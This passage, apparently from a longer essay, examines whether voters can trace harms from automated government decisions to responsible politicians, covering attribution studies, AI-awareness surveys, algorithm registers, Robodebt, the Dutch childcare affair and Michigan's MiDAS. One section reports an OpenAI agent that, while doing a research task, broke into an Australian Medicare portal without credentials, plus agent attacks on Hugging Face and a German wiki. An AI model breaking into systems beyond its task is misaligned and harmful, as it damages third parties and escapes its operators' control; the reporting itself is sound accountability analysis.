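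Voters had some reason to reward governors. State revenues held up better than forecasters had expected, so governors had considerable freedom in spending the aid, and some may have spent it well. Clemens and colleagues found that extra aid led to fewer deaths from Covid-19 and higher disposable incomes. But the differences in aid that the study measures arose because small states have as many senators as large ones, which no governor was responsible for. Secretaries of state seem to have done even less to deserve the extra votes.

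Some voters may not have thought about federal aid at all. If they had more money and fewer of their neighbours died, they could have decided that the state was well governed and voted for whoever was in office.

Other evidence suggests that voters misplace credit and blame. Hamel mentions a study by Shepherd in which Medicaid expansion increased support for Democrats even in states where Republicans were wholly responsible for it. He also cites work by Sances on voters who punished the president for local tax increases. If a national law let city agencies rely on AI systems with few checks, and a city's services got worse, its mayor could lose the next election while the legislators who passed the law kept their seats.

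### Which links the studies test

These studies are easy to confuse because each reports a change in votes, but they provide evidence about different steps in tracing an effect to a politician.

| Study | Effect on people | Connected it to government? | Chose the responsible politician? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel, WPA | A government job | Apparently | Yes, Roosevelt's party, and less so Southern Democrats who opposed the New Deal |
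| Hamel, PWA | A job with a private firm | Apparently not | No sign of credit to anyone |
| Rendleman and Yoder | A larger tax refund | Apparently, for about a year | Yes, the governor |
| Stokes | Turbines close to home | Yes | Yes, the province and not the federal government |
| Urpelainen and Zhang | Turbines in the district | Unclear | Favoured the party that supports wind power, whoever was in office |
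| Clemens and colleagues | Higher incomes and fewer deaths | Unclear | Often not, since governors gained more than senators |

The last two columns are inferred from votes and approval ratings. None of these researchers asked people why they voted as they did, so a woman who voted for Roosevelt out of gratitude for her husband's WPA job looks the same in the data as one who voted for him because of a radio speech.

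In every case people also had something specific to notice, such as a job, a refund or a turbine. Most of the effects arrived within a few years of the policy, and they affected some people much more than others. Nobody has run a comparable study of a loss that builds up slowly and affects everybody a little.

Hamel's method would struggle to detect how voters respond to a gradual loss of human control to AI. The model subtracts anything that happened to all the counties in a state at the same time, which is how it removes Roosevelt's general popularity. If AI systems took over decisions at the same rate in every county, the model would subtract that too. The estimate would show no effect on voting whether people had failed to notice the change or had noticed it everywhere and punished the government for it.

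## Whether people know when AI takes part in decisions about them

A voter whose benefit claim has gone wrong may not know that AI was involved, in which case she has no reason to ask which politicians let her welfare office use it. Three facts would help her. One is that welfare offices use AI to assess claims, which she could learn from the news. Another is that an AI system assessed her own claim, which she could normally learn only from the office that handled it. The third is which public body chose the system, because that would lead her towards someone who answers to voters.

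Researchers have mostly measured the general kind of knowledge.

### What people have heard of

In late 2024 two British research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked 3,513 UK residents whether they had heard of eight uses of AI. The results appeared in March 2025 in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*

| Use of AI | Had heard of it |
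|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% |
| Assessing how likely a person is to repay a loan | 24% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% |

At most half had heard of the eighth use, assessing the risk of cancer from a scan.

People knew most about the uses of AI that get the most media coverage, which are not always the ones most likely to affect them. Driverless cars, for example, were not yet part of everyday life in Britain, while AI was already helping to assess people for loans and benefits. Awareness of these assessments had not risen significantly since the previous survey in 2022/23, even as public services adopted them.

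The sample was good. It came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, 62% of those invited took part, and interviewers telephoned people who did not use the internet. But the 18% covers all adults, and people who claim benefits may be better informed than the rest. Some respondents may also have said yes to something that only sounded plausible, in which case the true figure is lower.

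Few people had heard of AI in welfare assessments, yet 59% said it concerned them, up from 44% in the earlier survey. Even if everyone who had heard of it was concerned, at least 41% of the public were worried about something they had probably just learned about from the questionnaire. Arnold called such concerns potential preferences. They would start to matter in an election if an instigator told voters what the researchers told their respondents.

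A more recent figure is less reliable. In a 2026 poll, 75% of 1,000 UK adults could not name any way government was using AI, according to Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*. Appian, which sells software for automating office processes, commissioned the poll, and one of its managers used the results to argue that government should build AI into its core processes. Naming a use from memory is also much harder than recognising one from a description. Since 90% of people in the 2024 survey had heard of police facial recognition, most of the 75% had probably heard of at least one government use. They may not have thought of it, or may not have counted the police as government. The poll is still relevant to elections, because voters don't have a list of government AI systems in front of them when they decide whom to support.

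Most people know about AI in general. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% of adults were at least aware of AI, and 59% had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the previous three months. But its questions about use were mainly about tools people operate themselves, such as chatbots, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. The same survey found that people were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them. Someone could use a chatbot every day without learning how her welfare office sorts its claims.

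The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports what people in OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, expect of government agencies that use AI. Only 34% were confident that agencies would be transparent about how and where they used it. About as many people were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas (37%) as were not (36%). Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. The question was about how agencies "could use AI in the future", although the OECD had already collected 200 examples of governments using it. The answers therefore measure expectations, and people could be confident without knowing that their own government already used AI.

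The OECD also found that people who knew more about AI were more optimistic about government's use of it. So if governments told people more, it would not necessarily turn them against AI in public services, though the people who know most about AI may have liked it to begin with.

### Using AI without recognising it

In November and December 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, a question much like Mettler's. Only 36% said yes, while 50% said no and 14% were not sure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 99% had used at least one of them that week and 83% had used at least four.

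The gap between 99% and 36% is 63 percentage points, ten more than the gap Mettler found for government programmes. But Gallup's results include people who were unsure, while everyone in Mettler's results answered yes or no. If half of Gallup's unsure group had said yes when pressed, 43% would have acknowledged using AI, which happens to be the same share as in Mettler's survey.

Part of Gallup's gap probably comes from how people define AI, as SoRelle and Shanks suspected of Mettler's. Gallup defined AI as computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. A person may know that a computer predicts the weather and still not think her weather app fits this definition. The answers about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are harder to explain this way. Among people who had just said they had not used an AI product, 35% had used a voice assistant in the past week.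 More Americans would probably acknowledge using AI now that so many have tried a chatbot.

A person who opens a navigation app at least knows that she has used the app, so Gallup could read her a list of products and count the ones she had used. Someone whose bank uses AI to score her loan application has not used a product that she could later report. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about personal experience only for chatbots, because its researchers thought people would probably find it difficult to say whether they had experienced the other uses, such as loan decisions.

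Unlike Mettler's respondents, a claimant who hears that some welfare offices use AI cannot tell from memory whether hers did. To measure an acknowledgement gap for AI decisions, a researcher would need an agency's or lender's own list of the people its system had assessed, and could then ask them whether they thought AI had played a part.

### Britain's register of algorithms

Public bodies could supply some of the missing information. In November 2021 the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose and how it affects decisions. Anyone can read the completed records on the government's website.

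At first the scheme was voluntary, and very few bodies took part. It had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). That implies only about six from the first two and a half years. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to publish records. That December, the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which organisations and tools the rule covered.

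Even then the records came slowly. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official who had to get departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would submit their records at once. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 records by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which collects the records, has since counted 136 from 73 public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, is one of the two bodies with the most records.

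It is hard to judge how complete the published records are. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool within the scheme's scope that they had identified as of March 2025. This claim does not cover tools that departments overlooked or adopted after March 2025, or tools used by the agencies attached to departments, which are now also required to publish. According to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, the government only encourages the wider public sector to take part, so local councils, which run services such as social care, can choose whether to publish. Public bodies can also withhold information if publishing it might, for example, damage law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people to cheat the system.

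Someone who finds the right record can learn that a named body chose to use a particular tool. If that body is a government department, a minister answers for it in Parliament, so the record helps with the last link in Arnold's chain. It helps much less with the earlier links. A claimant can't look up her own case, and she would have to suspect an algorithm was involved before she thought to look. Journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians are more likely to read the records, and they could act as instigators.

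We don't yet know whether the public has learned anything from the records. The Ada Lovelace Institute did its survey before the government had published most of them, so its 18% figure doesn't measure their effect. The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust as one of its achievements for March 2026, but gives no results.

### Registers in Australia and the United States

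In Australia, it can be easier to find out that Parliament allowed an agency to automate its decisions than whether the agency does so. In October 2025 the information commissioner's office examined what 23 agencies had published about automated decisions, which the law authorised all of them to make. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four agencies (17%) disclosed making such decisions. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming whether they made any, and ten did not mention them.

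Some of the 19 agencies may never have used their powers, so they were not necessarily all hiding something. The reviewers found outside evidence of automation at only two of them. But a citizen reading the websites could not have told which agencies had automated.

One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could be true if the agency did not regard a fee calculator as AI, but it would still have given the wrong impression to someone who wanted to know whether a person had calculated their fee. The commissioner's office therefore recommended that agencies disclose all automation they use to make decisions, from simple calculators to machine learning.

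Since February 2025, Australian agencies have also had to publish statements about their use of AI. A review led by University of Sydney researchers found that many of these were hard to find or told readers little of use, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

The United States has a larger register. In December 2020 Trump signed an executive order that required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it checked. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses.

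Like the British records, the federal inventories can help people connect a system with the agency that chose it, but not with their own cases. They also miss many of the decisions that matter most to people on low incomes, because they don't cover software used by the state agencies that decide who qualifies for Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment insurance.

### Telling the person concerned

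A claimant is much more likely to read her decision letter than a public register. If the letter had to mention any use of AI in the decision, she would find out without having to suspect it first.

In September 2026 a committee of British MPs and peers recommended a duty on organisations to tell people when AI is used in systems that could significantly affect them, as Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reported. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said its proposals were fundamentally about making sure individuals know when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

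The committee's main concern was that people cannot challenge a decision properly if they don't know how it was made. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, mention one of the committee's examples, in which an employer's AI monitoring led to disciplinary action that the evidence did not support. An employee who doesn't know about the monitoring may argue with her manager about her conduct when she should be questioning the software.

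The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) treats the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm as a separate problem from lack of transparency. Notifying people that AI was used would help with transparency but might not identify the cause. Suppose a letter tells a claimant that her council used AI in assessing her housing application. The AI system may have wrongly marked her as low priority, or it may only have summarised her documents for an official who would have refused her anyway. She knows that AI was involved in her case, which she wouldn't learn from a register, but she doesn't know whether it changed the outcome.

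Nothing has come into force as a result of the committee's report, and the government's reply was due by November 14, 2026. Not everyone agrees that Britain needs a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee it did not consider the challenges to privacy and data protection "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

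Data protection law in Britain and the EU already requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that software makes by itself. If an official has to confirm each of the software's recommendations, the organisation may take the view that a human made the decision and the rule does not apply. The committee argued that a human's presence should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the AI system's output. An official who has to confirm 200 recommendations a day may also lack the time.

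The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further because it also covers AI systems that only assist a human decision-maker. It contains three measures that could help a citizen trace a decision:

- An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.
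- Somebody whom such a decision significantly affects can ask the organisation to explain what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.
- Developers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. The public will be able to read most entries, but not those on policing and migration.

A claimant could use these measures one after another. She would learn from the notice that an AI system took part, might learn from the explanation whether it mattered, and would see in the database that her welfare office had chosen to use it. Together, these measures cover more of the chain than any other measure discussed here. They work less well for decisions by private companies. A loan applicant could learn from the database that a firm sells software for scoring applications, but not that her bank had bought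 it, because private companies do not have to register their use.

Most of this was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation and the database rely on the same definition of high-risk uses, so they can do little for a claimant before then. Nobody yet knows how many organisations will comply, how clear their notices will be, or whether anyone will read them. If an agency adds a notice to the small print of every letter, people may learn as little from it as they do from cookie warnings on websites.

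The European Commission said the postponement was needed because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. But the postponement is itself a permissive decision, and a hard one to trace. If a welfare office uses AI to refuse a woman's claim in early 2027 and doesn't tell her that it did so, part of the reason she wasn't told is that European politicians postponed a deadline in an amending law the year before. She would need to know that AI was involved before she could find this out.

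### New York's question about automation

People may notice losing a job to AI much sooner than they notice AI in a benefits office. New York State has tried to record such job losses. It requires larger employers to notify the state before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 it has asked them on the notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs and, if so, which technology. The state publishes layoff notices, so in principle a worker, a journalist or a union could find out that an employer blamed AI.

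This would help connect a lost job to the AI system that replaced the worker, an early link in the chain. So far it has supplied very little information. Bloomberg reported that no employer had answered yes in the months after the question appeared.

That could mean that AI had not yet caused any mass layoffs in New York, but employers fill in the form themselves and have little to gain from saying yes, so their answers don't settle the matter. Some may not know. If a firm buys AI software in the same year that it loses a big customer, its managers might struggle to say which of the two led to 60 layoffs. A firm can also shrink without layoffs, by not replacing staff who leave, and then it has no notice to file. The person it would have hired next year is as hard to identify as the future tenants, in Pierson's example, of houses that governments never built.

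Even an employer that answers yes tells the state nothing about government's part in the layoffs. The worker would have to connect her employer's decision to something politicians did or chose not to do, and most people do not see job losses mainly in those terms. In Gallup's survey, 32% of Americans said that dealing with the jobs AI displaces was mostly up to business, 16% said it was mostly up to government, and 52% held the two equally responsible. Many people might therefore be willing to ask what government had done if they learned that they had lost their jobs to AI.

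## Cases in which an automated harm was traced back to government

Few people know when AI is involved in decisions about them, but people have sometimes traced harm from automated decisions back to government. Some of the best-documented cases come from Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan. In each, a public agency trying to recover overpayments demanded money from thousands of people who owed nothing or much less than it claimed. Most of the software applied fixed rules, although the Dutch agency also used a machine-learning model.

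### Australia's Robodebt scheme

In 2015 the Australian cabinet approved an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had a record of their earnings for the whole year. If the two did not match and the person did not supply old payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

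Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having earned that much while she was on benefits. If that income would have cut her payment by A$200 a fortnight, she would get a demand for A$2,600, although she had reported everything correctly.

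Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. A statement by the Prime Minister, whose Labor government took office in 2022, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

The harm was obvious to these people. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament who took up their complaints early on, describes threatening letters, aggressive debt recovery and years spent trying to prove that they owed nothing. When the letters went out in large numbers in late 2016, recipients compared their cases on social media and through the website #NotMyDebt. They knew which agency was demanding the money, but it took another three years to establish that the demands were unlawful.

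Part of the reason is that officials hid what they knew. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would not be lawful without new legislation. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that ran the scheme, intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the department responsible for welfare policy, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, she concealed the legal advice. The Ombudsman's report that April criticised how the scheme treated people but did not call it unlawful.

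The appeals system also hid the problem from the public. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the department did not appeal, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of his decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing such rulings when they raise important points of law.

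In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department then dropped the debt, which left the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to a summary of the royal commission's report by Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024).

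The royal commission had powers that no individual claimant or journalist has. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It found that Morrison, who was social services minister when cabinet approved the scheme, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the scheme's legality. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

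The NACC at first refused to investigate the six people. Hundreds of people complained, and the *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate* (2024) criticised how the commissioner had acted after declaring a conflict of interest. The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 and reported in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

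Monash Lens explains that the NACC cleared Morrison because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. It argues that ministers can escape responsibility for a policy by saying that nobody advised them of the problem. Eleven years after the decision, investigators had established in detail what each official did but still disagreed about how much responsibility belonged to the politician in charge. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million to settle a class action.

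### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax service pays parents part of the cost of childcare, usually in advance. For years, it demanded the whole year's benefit back if it found that a parent had not paid her own share or could not document the payment. A parent who had received €15,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

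From 2013, the Dutch tax service used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority reported in 2020 that the service had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator. But much of the harm came from the harsh repayment rule and from officials who treated whole groups of parents as suspects.

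In 2014, for instance, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The families noticed when the payments stopped and demands for repayment arrived. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency, pursued their cases for years. In 2017, the national ombudsman concluded that the tax service had treated the families unfairly. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, whose party was in the governing coalition, kept questioning ministers, and journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents.

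In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax service, had already resigned a year earlier. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, social affairs minister in Rutte's previous cabinet, had stepped down as Labour leader the day before.

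The parents could connect their losses to the tax service long before anyone could connect those losses to the model. The letters did not mention a risk score, and the score only affected whom officials checked, so a mother could know that she had been refused a benefit without knowing that software had helped to pick her file. The public learned about the model because people were already investigating the tax service for something else.

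### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. If they conflicted, it sent the claimant a list of questions, often through an online account that she had stopped checking when she found work. If she did not answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without any official reading the case.

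The agency could then demand repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount. Someone who had received $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages or tax refunds, and some people learned they had been accused only when they lost a refund.

The Sugar Law Center, a Detroit non-profit, helped bring a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and other claimants started a class action in the state courts that September. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed the state to review its old cases. In December 2016 the agency disclosed that it had re-examined 22,427 of the software's findings and that 93% of them, nearly 21,000, were wrong.

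The harm was mostly traced only as far as the agency. The state moved the agency's director to another job, and lawsuits named other agency officials and the companies that had supplied the software. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action. By then Michigan had a new governor from the other party, whose administration had inherited the case.

### Did voters punish those responsible?

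| | Robodebt | Dutch affair | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to automate | 2015, by cabinet | Risk model in use from 2013 | Software in use from October 2013 |
| First complaints | By late 2016 | 2014 | By early 2015 |
| Elections before any admission | 2016 and 2019: government won both | 2017: prime minister stayed in office | 2014: governor won re-election |
| Public proof | November 2019, Federal Court | August 2017, ombudsman; December 2020, parliamentary committee | December 2016, agency's own review |
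| Official admission | November 2019 in court; apology in June 2020 | Apology to some parents in 2019; cabinet resigned in January 2021 | December 2016 |
| Next election | May 2022: government lost | March 2021: prime minister's party gained a seat | November 2018: governor's party lost the office |

In the Michigan column, "next election" means the next election for governor. In all three cases, at least one election took place after the automation began and before the government admitted anything was wrong. If Wilson had shown the Ombudsman the legal advice in 2017, Australians might have known the scheme was unlawful before they voted in May 2019, though that might not have changed many votes.

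The Dutch result is the most surprising. The government resigned over the affair, but in the election two months later its four coalition parties rose from 76 to 78 of the 150 seats, and Rutte's own party went from 33 to 34. Rutte returned as prime minister with the same four parties. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and many voters may have cared more about who would manage it.

The victims were also too few to change the result by themselves. If 30,000 families had two voters each and all of them had turned against the coalition, that would have been 60,000 votes, and a seat took about 70,000. The affair could affect the result only if it also changed the votes of people who had never received a demand. Some of those people would have struggled to find a party to punish, because Labour, then in opposition, had governed with Rutte when much of the harm occurred.

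Voters rewarded Omtzigt, who had helped to expose the affair, with more than 340,000 personal votes, although his party fell from 19 seats to 15. Leijten's Socialist Party, which had also helped to expose it, fell from 14 to 9. Omtzigt later founded New Social Contract, which won 20 seats in 2023 but lost all of them in October 2025, after he had left politics and the party had spent a difficult period in government.

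In Australia, the government that had run Robodebt lost the 2022 election to Labor, which had promised a royal commission into the scheme. But voters were also unhappy about the cost of living and climate policy, and many disliked Prime Minister Scott Morrison for other reasons. Two by-elections in 2023, both in seats vacated by former Robodebt ministers, suggest how little a single result can show. In April, Alan Tudge's old seat swung more than 6 points to Labor, the first time in over a century that an Australian government had won a seat from the opposition at a by-election. In July, eight days after the royal commission reported, Stuart Robert's old seat swung more than 2 points away from Labor.

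Taken separately, these two contests support opposite conclusions. Neither former minister was on the ballot, and the candidates and local issues differed.

We can learn even less about MiDAS from Michigan's 2018 election. The governor, Rick Snyder, could not run again because of term limits. His administration was also in trouble over lead in Flint's drinking water, and Republicans did badly across the country that year. The Democrat, Gretchen Whitmer, won by about 400,000 votes, roughly ten times the number of people the software had accused.

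A better test would compare places with many demands with places that had few, as Hamel did for the New Deal programmes.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal. It got the server to run its commands without an account or password and read parts of the site's internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

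In this case, unlike that of the student with a false debt, no Australian received a letter or lost money, so nobody outside the company had an obvious reason to ask what had happened. Dates are in Australian time.

| Who knew | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | 54 |
| Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 11 September | 84 |
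| Advisers to the responsible minister | 17 September | 90 |
| The prime minister's office | 19 September | 92 |
| The public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach in Australia while reviewing its agents' past activity. It had started the review after an earlier, more conspicuous incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Hugging Face itself had made that attack public.

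OpenAI then emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where staff read the message about a day and a half later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. He apologised for the delay. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

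The email gave the government the facts, but the public still had to wait for the government to release them. Documents tabled in parliament in November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, show that staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. In a text message on 18 September, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach six days later, so any such agreement can't have delayed the news for long. But Australians learned of the breach only after a foreign company decided to tell an agency and the government decided to tell the public.

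*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an incident that dominated the headlines in Australia, where people value Medicare highly. Albanese later called its direct implications minor, but Australians were interested once somebody told them about it.

The government's part in the breach is harder to see. The portal was an old system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the minister has since asked officials to move its data to a better-protected site. Australia also had no law that clearly required AI companies to report what their agents had done. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, as Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes. Leaving that choice to the companies was a permissive decision,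 even if no minister consciously made it.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly. The legislation is due in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider" making it mandatory. The government has published the recommendations but not the review, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Voters therefore can't check whether the review faulted the government's handling of the old portal.

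Journalists can sometimes reveal what a company has not disclosed. In another incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

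### What the traced cases had in common

The victims in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan had evidence that the agency lacked or ignored. A woman who receives a demand for A$2,600 knows whether she worked that winter, and her payslips can prove it. The demand also states the sum and comes from an agency she can write to, appeal against or sue. Because thousands of people received similar demands at about the same time, they could find one another and see that the mistakes followed a pattern.

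The victims also needed persistent allies. González Pérez worked on her clients' cases for years before the cabinet fell, and Victoria Legal Aid had to find a second claimant after the department dropped the first woman's debt. Legislators could demand documents and question ministers. The Medicare breach had no victims of this kind, and legislators, journalists and officials got involved only after OpenAI sent its email.

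The same kind of automation is much harder to challenge when it doesn't involve a demand for money. Australia now uses a tool to decide how much help older people get at home. A November 2026 report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, found that the tool often underestimates what people need and that human assessors are not allowed to correct it. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes the findings and the group's warning that people may not know whether an algorithm decided their case. An older man who should get six hours of help a week but gets four has nothing like a payslip to prove the tool wrong. He might blame the assessor who visited him or assume that everyone gets four hours.

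### The harms that leave no case to study

The theory gives good reasons to think that a letter and a sum of money make an automated harm traceable, but these cases can't establish it. They have a selection problem, because harms that nobody traced never led to a royal commission, a lawsuit or a chapter in a book.

Suppose a country has 200 faulty government systems. Half send people demands for money, and half quietly give people less than they should get. Investigators trace 20 of the first kind and one of the second. A researcher who collects the traced cases will find that 20 of the 21 (95%) involve a demand for money, although only half of the faulty systems send such demands.

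Now suppose that in a second country, 190 of the 200 systems send demands, and investigators trace one in ten systems of either kind. The researcher will have 20 cases, and 19 of them (again 95%) will involve a demand. A demand makes a harm twenty times as likely to be traced in the first country but makes no difference in the second. Yet the two sets of cases look almost identical, and neither shows that about 180 faulty systems went unnoticed.

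If we study only cases in which people traced the harm to government, citizens will seem good at tracing harms, since they eventually succeeded in every case. Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and MiDAS show that people can trace a harm when they have a demand for repayment and determined allies, but these cases don't show how often people succeed.

Researchers could learn more by starting with automated systems rather than known scandals. Michigan's review is a partial example, because the agency re-examined thousands of old findings, including those of people who had never complained. Researchers could check how many of the wrongly accused people had appealed, which would give a rough idea of how many errors would have stayed hidden without the review.

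By October 2026, OpenAI's search of its records had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Researchers could also ask each of these organisations whether it had noticed anything before OpenAI got in touch, and so estimate how often targets detect such incidents on their own. The estimate would depend on how thoroughly OpenAI had searched and what it counted as an incident, and a company has some reason to keep the count low.

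Governments could also look for errors without waiting for complaints. The royal commission recommended that Australia consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, a Senate committee asked the government to carry out this recommendation. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity was still calling for compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent watchdog.

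## Whether a slow loss of human control could be traced to the decisions that allowed it

An audit can reveal that a benefits system wrongly refuses people, but it may find nothing wrong when every system does what its buyer wants while people have less and less say over how their institutions work. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of control could happen and could become permanent.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

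Governments and economies serve people imperfectly, but much better than they might. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People deliberately steer institutions, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to fund schools even if it doesn't care what voters think. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may protect people more than voting does, and that we overlook this because institutions have always needed people.

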